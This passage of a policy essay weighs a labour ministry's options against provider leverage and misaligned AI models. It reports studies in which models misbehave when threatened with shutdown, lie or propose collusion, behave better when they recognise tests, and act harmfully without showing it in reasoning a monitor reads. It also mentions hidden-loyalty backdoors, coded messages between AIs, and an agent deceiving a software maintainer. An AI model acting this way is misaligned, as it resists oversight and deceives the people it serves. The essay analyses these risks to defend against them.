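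Studies disagree about whether better models are more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinct patterns of failure when they wrote programs. On its measure of similarity, the least correlated pair scored 0.80 and the most correlated pair of weak models scored 2.40. Its results may differ from those of Kim's team because there are many more ways to get a program wrong than a question with four possible answers. *CogGym* (2026), which compares AI models' judgements with those of people in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments.

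All these studies count mistakes, and two models can make the same mistakes without having the same aims. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring aims. It tested ten models in 35 simulated office jobs, where each model faced a threat to its work, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of a tool, and had an opportunity to misbehave. Almost every developer's models misbehaved sometimes, but the rates differed by as much as 62 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate near zero, and two Gemini models had the highest rates. Switching suppliers could therefore help a great deal, provided that the ministry tests the new model first.

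A buyer can judge an AI's behaviour better by the particular model than by the company that made it. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counted emails in which AI agents in a simulated market lied, manipulated others or proposed collusion. The rate of such emails averaged 15 per cent across five Anthropic models, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so models from one company differed about as much as companies did.

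Nobody has measured how often two developers' models acquire the same hidden aim, so the 50 per cent in the example is only an illustration. There is some reason to expect a link. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that serious misalignment in one developer's model is evidence about the others, because its theoretical causes, such as badly specified rewards, are not specific to one company's training. A ministry can at least measure how often both models make mistakes on the same claims in its own work, by giving them a thousand old claims with known answers and counting those that both get wrong.

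### Contracts and joint bargaining

A contract can require a provider to give notice before it withdraws a model, forbid it to change the model silently, and set damages for breaking either term. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a vendor's power to modify or withdraw a closed model remains a supply risk whatever its current usage policy says. A contract is better than a policy because a court can enforce it, but enforcement may take weeks, and the provider will obey its home state over the contract.

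An AI system isn't a party to the contract and has no money to pay damages, but the contract can still help against a misaligned model by binding the provider. The provider could promise to keep the previous version ready, to report misconduct it finds anywhere, and to let the ministry's auditors examine the model. These clauses shorten the time it takes to notice and replace a misaligned model. They help little if the provider doesn't know what its model is doing, or if the previous version has the same aim as the current one.

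Customers can also bargain together, as Yasmine Abdillahi recommends for African countries. By the earlier figures, ten ministries that threatened to leave together would put $400 million of the provider's profit at risk. But without a second supplier, leaving would cost them $1.5 billion, so the provider might not believe them. A second supplier would cut their combined loss to $105 million and make the threat credible. The main advantage of a bloc may be that its members can share the cost of a fallback that none could afford alone.

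A misaligned model would lose nothing from a boycott unless it cared about the provider's revenue. The bloc could still use its purchasing power to get better access for testers. But it should turn down the discount for buying a single model, because a hidden flaw in that model would reach every member's ministry.

### Tests, monitors and people

Alignment testing checks for aims that a developer would reject, so it does little to detect a slant that the developer wants. A model that a company has trained to oppose taxes on its own data centres could pass the company's tests. The ministry needs tests based on its own instructions, because these can reveal unwanted behaviour whether it came from the company or the model. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) also points out that developers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own systems.

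Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. Zhang and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise by hiding the threat and the opportunity among routine emails and files. They also found that a model could act harmfully without showing in its written reasoning that it understood the situation, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning may miss the harmful action. GPT-5 mini judged all the responses, including those of four other OpenAI models. *Pressure Reveals Character* warns that AI judges may share the blind spots of the models they judge, so the rankings in *AM-Bench* need checking with another judge.

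Independent monitoring examines real decisions, so it can catch a slant from any source, but the monitor must be independent of that source, whether it is the provider or the model. A monitoring firm with no connection to the provider might still use the provider's model, and could then miss a slant that comes from the model. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

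Some checks don't need another AI model. A simple program can recalculate each benefit from the income and family details in the file, and it has no goals that could lead it to favour anybody. Ghanem notes that such fixed checks can restore independence, but only for the kinds of error they cover. The program could detect an underpayment but not a slanted judgement about whether a claimant's hardship was real.

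People could judge hardship if they stayed in practice. Suppose the ministry keeps enough assessors to raise the daily value of its fallback from $0.5 million to $1.2 million. The loss from a cut-off then falls from $150 million to (2.0 − 1.2) × 90 + 15 = $87 million, whether a company, a government or a model stops the work. The assessors would also notice if the hardship rules became narrower, which helps protect the ministry against a slow loss of control that nobody intends.

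This protection weakens unless the assessors continue to judge claims themselves. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking and leads people to accept a system's answers despite contradictions. Ghanem adds that a reviewer who reads the machine's answer first no longer gives an independent judgement. The ministry could have assessors decide a random sample of claims before they see the model's answer, which would maintain their skills and let the ministry measure the model's errors.

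### Withdrawal and recall

A provider that can withdraw a model can threaten its customers or recall a model that proves dangerous. Officials who feared a hacking tool saw the June 2026 order against Anthropic as a recall, while customers abroad saw it as a demonstration of leverage. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers a developer has while hosting a model: watching how people use it, limiting or revoking their access, updating its safeguards and shutting it down. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that somebody else downloads.

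*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares two releases. After outside testers found that a closed model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, its developer could reverse the release. OpenAI could not reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and organisations that build on the model inherit its flaws.

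For a single ministry, the choice depends on how likely each danger is. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance over the life of a contract that the provider or its home state will cut off the service, causing a loss of $150 million. A local copy would avoid that expected loss of $7.5 million. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that costs $0.3 million a day. The provider hears from many customers, so it would find the flaw and withdraw the model after 20 days, while the ministry alone would take 200. The extra 180 days would cost $54 million, an expected loss of $5.4 million. On these invented figures the local copy is slightly better, ignoring the cost of running it. If the chance of a flaw were 15 per cent, the expected loss from the slower response would rise to $8.1 million and the rented service would be better.

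That drawback arises mostly because the ministry doesn't know about the flaw. If the developer warned everyone who had downloaded the model, the ministry could switch off its copy without the developer having any power over it. This would avoid much of the conflict, but only if the ministry acts on the warning and can manage without the model.

A warning would also have no effect on people who want the dangerous features. *MAIAM* describes how someone with the weights can remove the safeguards, connect the model to tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. This matters more the better an open-weight model is as a fallback. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the company found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on a test of practical biological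 knowledge that might help someone cause harm.

*MAIAM* would allow open weights for less capable systems and withhold them for the most capable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes releasing models in tiers, depending on their demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. A labour ministry would lose little under such a rule, because assessing benefit claims doesn't require a model that can break into computers. It could rent the newest model and keep an older, well-tested open-weight model as a reserve. A country that wants the best AI to defend its networks would still face the full conflict, because the ability it needs for defence may be the reason a model is recalled.

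A local copy doesn't end dependence either. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that a developer may stop publishing improved versions, which would leave an organisation that builds on them in a "dead end". Governments can also restrict the models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that technology companies publicly defended open-weight models in July 2026, after news that the United States was considering limits on Chinese ones. It advises dependent states to keep lawfully obtained copies and the machines to run them, because a download site may close.

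For the most capable models, someone has to be able to order a recall, and that party will have leverage. Rules can make this leverage harder to misuse. They could require a court or an independent safety body to confirm a recall within days, on published grounds, and require the provider to keep an older version running unless it had the same fault. These rules would do little to constrain a provider's home state if it rejected outside review, but they would make it harder for a company to present a commercial threat as a safety measure.

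| Safeguard | Against a provider or its home state | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Strong against a company, weak against a government that controls both suppliers | Depends on how far the models share flaws |
| Open-weight model run locally | Strong against withdrawal, though updates may stop | Removes the provider's recall and copies any flaw |
| Contract guarantees | Useful against a company, weak against its government | Indirect, through duties to report, repair and keep older versions |
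| Joint bargaining | Useful if the customers have a fallback | Can win access for testers, but a joint purchase spreads a flaw |
| Alignment testing | Weak unless the customer sets the tests | Useful, but a model may recognise the test |
| Independent monitoring | Strong at finding a slant if the monitor doesn't rely on the provider | Strong if the monitor doesn't share the model's blind spots |
| Maintained human fallback | Reduces the loss from a cut-off | Reduces the loss from replacing the model |

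### Misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo, who did the underlying research at OpenAI, thinks the field should stop separating misuse by people from misalignment of AI. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he says people will misuse AI agents mainly by instructing them to act on their own. Once instructed, a misused agent may act exactly as a misaligned one would. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AI systems that tries to take power illegitimately. Either the people or the AI systems might be in charge, and it's possible that nobody in the coalition would know which.

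Ngo's case is strongest on technical work. A company that monitors what users ask of a model needs much the same equipment as one that monitors what the model does. An insider might plant a hidden loyalty in a model, or the model might conceal a misaligned aim. In both cases some input will suddenly change the model's behaviour, so researchers can look for them with similar methods. He also compares a person jailbreaking a model to an AI system sending another a coded message to make it misbehave.

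Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, gives another reason to doubt the categories. She defines misuse as harm that the people involved wanted, misalignment as harm that the AI wanted and its makers did not, and an accident as harm from error that nobody in power wanted. She then describes AI that gives its owners what they want while damaging resources that belong to other people or to the future. The owners don't care about this damage and never asked for it, so asking whose wishes were fulfilled does little to classify it.

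Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, defend separate categories, though they don't mention Ngo. They argue that misalignment, harmful use, unsafe organisations and competition may have different causes and need different safeguards, and that their interaction doesn't justify merging them into one equation. The difference matters for recall. Giving a developer more power to withdraw its model is a protection if the model leads the coalition, but if the developer's managers lead it, the same measure gives them more power over everyone else.

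Ngo's definition also leaves out much of what a dependent country has to fear. A company that raises its price, or a government that lawfully restricts exports, may exert great pressure without taking power illegitimately. And dependence that nobody is exploiting involves no coalition. His term fits secret plots and coups better than the commercial and diplomatic pressure that historians call informal empire.

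Ngo doesn't claim that identity never matters. He says a misaligned model on a single server is a very different threat from one that a company has given to a million people or one that runs throughout an army. He wants regulators to ask mainly how large the actor is. People who fear small groups worry about spreading AI too widely, while people who fear companies and states worry about concentrating it, and Ngo wants a description of the threat that both can accept. Asking about size is useful for a regulator who has to choose between these worries, but it doesn't help the labour ministry decide whether to ask the provider for help.

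### Chiang's argument about capitalism

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that people who fear superintelligent AI are describing how technology companies already behave. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. He argues that technology companies pursue their goals just as single-mindedly, crush competitors and resist outside control, and he calls the imagined superintelligence "no-holds-barred capitalism". He worried less about Google's AI laboratory than about how hard it had become to run a business online without Google's services, which is a worry about dependence.

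Ted Chiang said in a 2021 interview, quoted in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*, that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, summarised in Vumetric's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he argues that however well-behaved an AI somebody builds, somebody else can build one that puts shareholder value first, and he expects most companies to prefer it. If he is right, alignment researchers who learn to make a model do exactly what its owner wants will have helped the owner without protecting the public from companies that use AI this way.

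The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang's 2017 essay in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and AI systems could both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value, but he thought it strange to use the resemblance to dismiss one of the two dangers. He compared this to concluding that the climate is safe because Hollywood celebrities who talk about global warming behave badly. He also disputed Chiang's account of where the argument about AI risk came from, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed it before technology billionaires took it up.

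Alexander's logic is sound. Chiang offers an explanation of why executives find the danger believable, but they could believe in it for bad reasons and still be right. Some of Alexander's readers complained that his post gave no reasons to expect dangerous AI. Others thought he had misread an essay that was mainly about capitalism, and one suggested worrying about both. Another argued that the two dangers are connected, because the companies most likely to build a very powerful AI mainly want money. The simulated vending business is a small example of that combination, since a model told to maximise profit threatened to cut off a customer's supplies.

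The two dangers can occur separately. If a charity or an elected government ran the same model, the operator would have no shareholders pressing it to exploit the labour ministry, so much of the danger Chiang describes would go away. But the model would still have any aim that its developers had failed to notice. When Chiang wrote in 2017, there was little evidence that models would act against the organisations running them. By 2026 several had done so, mostly in simulations, though AISI's agent, working for a government body that sold nothing, also deceived a real software maintainer.

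### Decisions that depend on the holder

The ministry can take several precautions before it knows who holds the leverage. It can keep its assessors in practice, store its records in a format other suppliers can read, and log every refusal. If its model is harming claimants, it can stop the model and investigate afterwards. Ngo is right that identifying the leader would only delay these steps.

The ministry does need to know what caused the refusals before it decides whose help to accept. If a misaligned model caused them, the provider's engineers are probably its best allies, and it should give them its records. If the provider's managers caused them, the ministry should send the records to a court or an independent auditor and keep its plans to itself. The kind of second supplier it needs also depends on the cause. A supplier with a different owner is enough if the problem is a company,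 but if the problem is a government, the supplier must be based in a different state. If the problem is a flaw that models might share, the second supplier's model must have a different training history.

Punishment and compensation also depend on the diagnosis. Chiang observes in his *New Yorker* essay, extracted on jmason.ie's *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023), that companies already avoid blame by saying they only did what "the algorithm" told them, although they had commissioned the algorithm. A manager who ordered the refusals would benefit if an investigator blamed a misaligned model. If the model did act on its own, a court could still hold the company responsible for carelessness, but it would usually treat that less severely than a deliberate order.

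Critics of AI companies also complain that talk of AI takeover distracts from the companies' power. Chiang considered whether companies spread this fear deliberately, and rejected the idea because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from such a distraction, was complacent about AI. *alignment is not all you need* makes a milder complaint that doesn't assume bad faith. It argues that discussions of misalignment and misuse often miss two problems that obedient AI wouldn't solve: the first developers could gain permanent power, and people whose work nobody needed would lose their economic leverage.

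Alexander makes the opposite complaint, that writers focus on the bad behaviour of one part of California and treat that as an answer to a scientific question about AI. Both complaints are fair against anyone who uses one danger to dismiss the other, but neither is evidence about how large either danger is.

The distinction matters more when someone proposes a law. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, both raised the competing Chinese open-weight models with American policymakers. A ban on such models would keep it possible to recall some dangerous systems, but it would also leave many customers with fewer ways to refuse an American company. Officials could easily overlook the second effect if they thought only about takeover, or the first if they thought only about company power.
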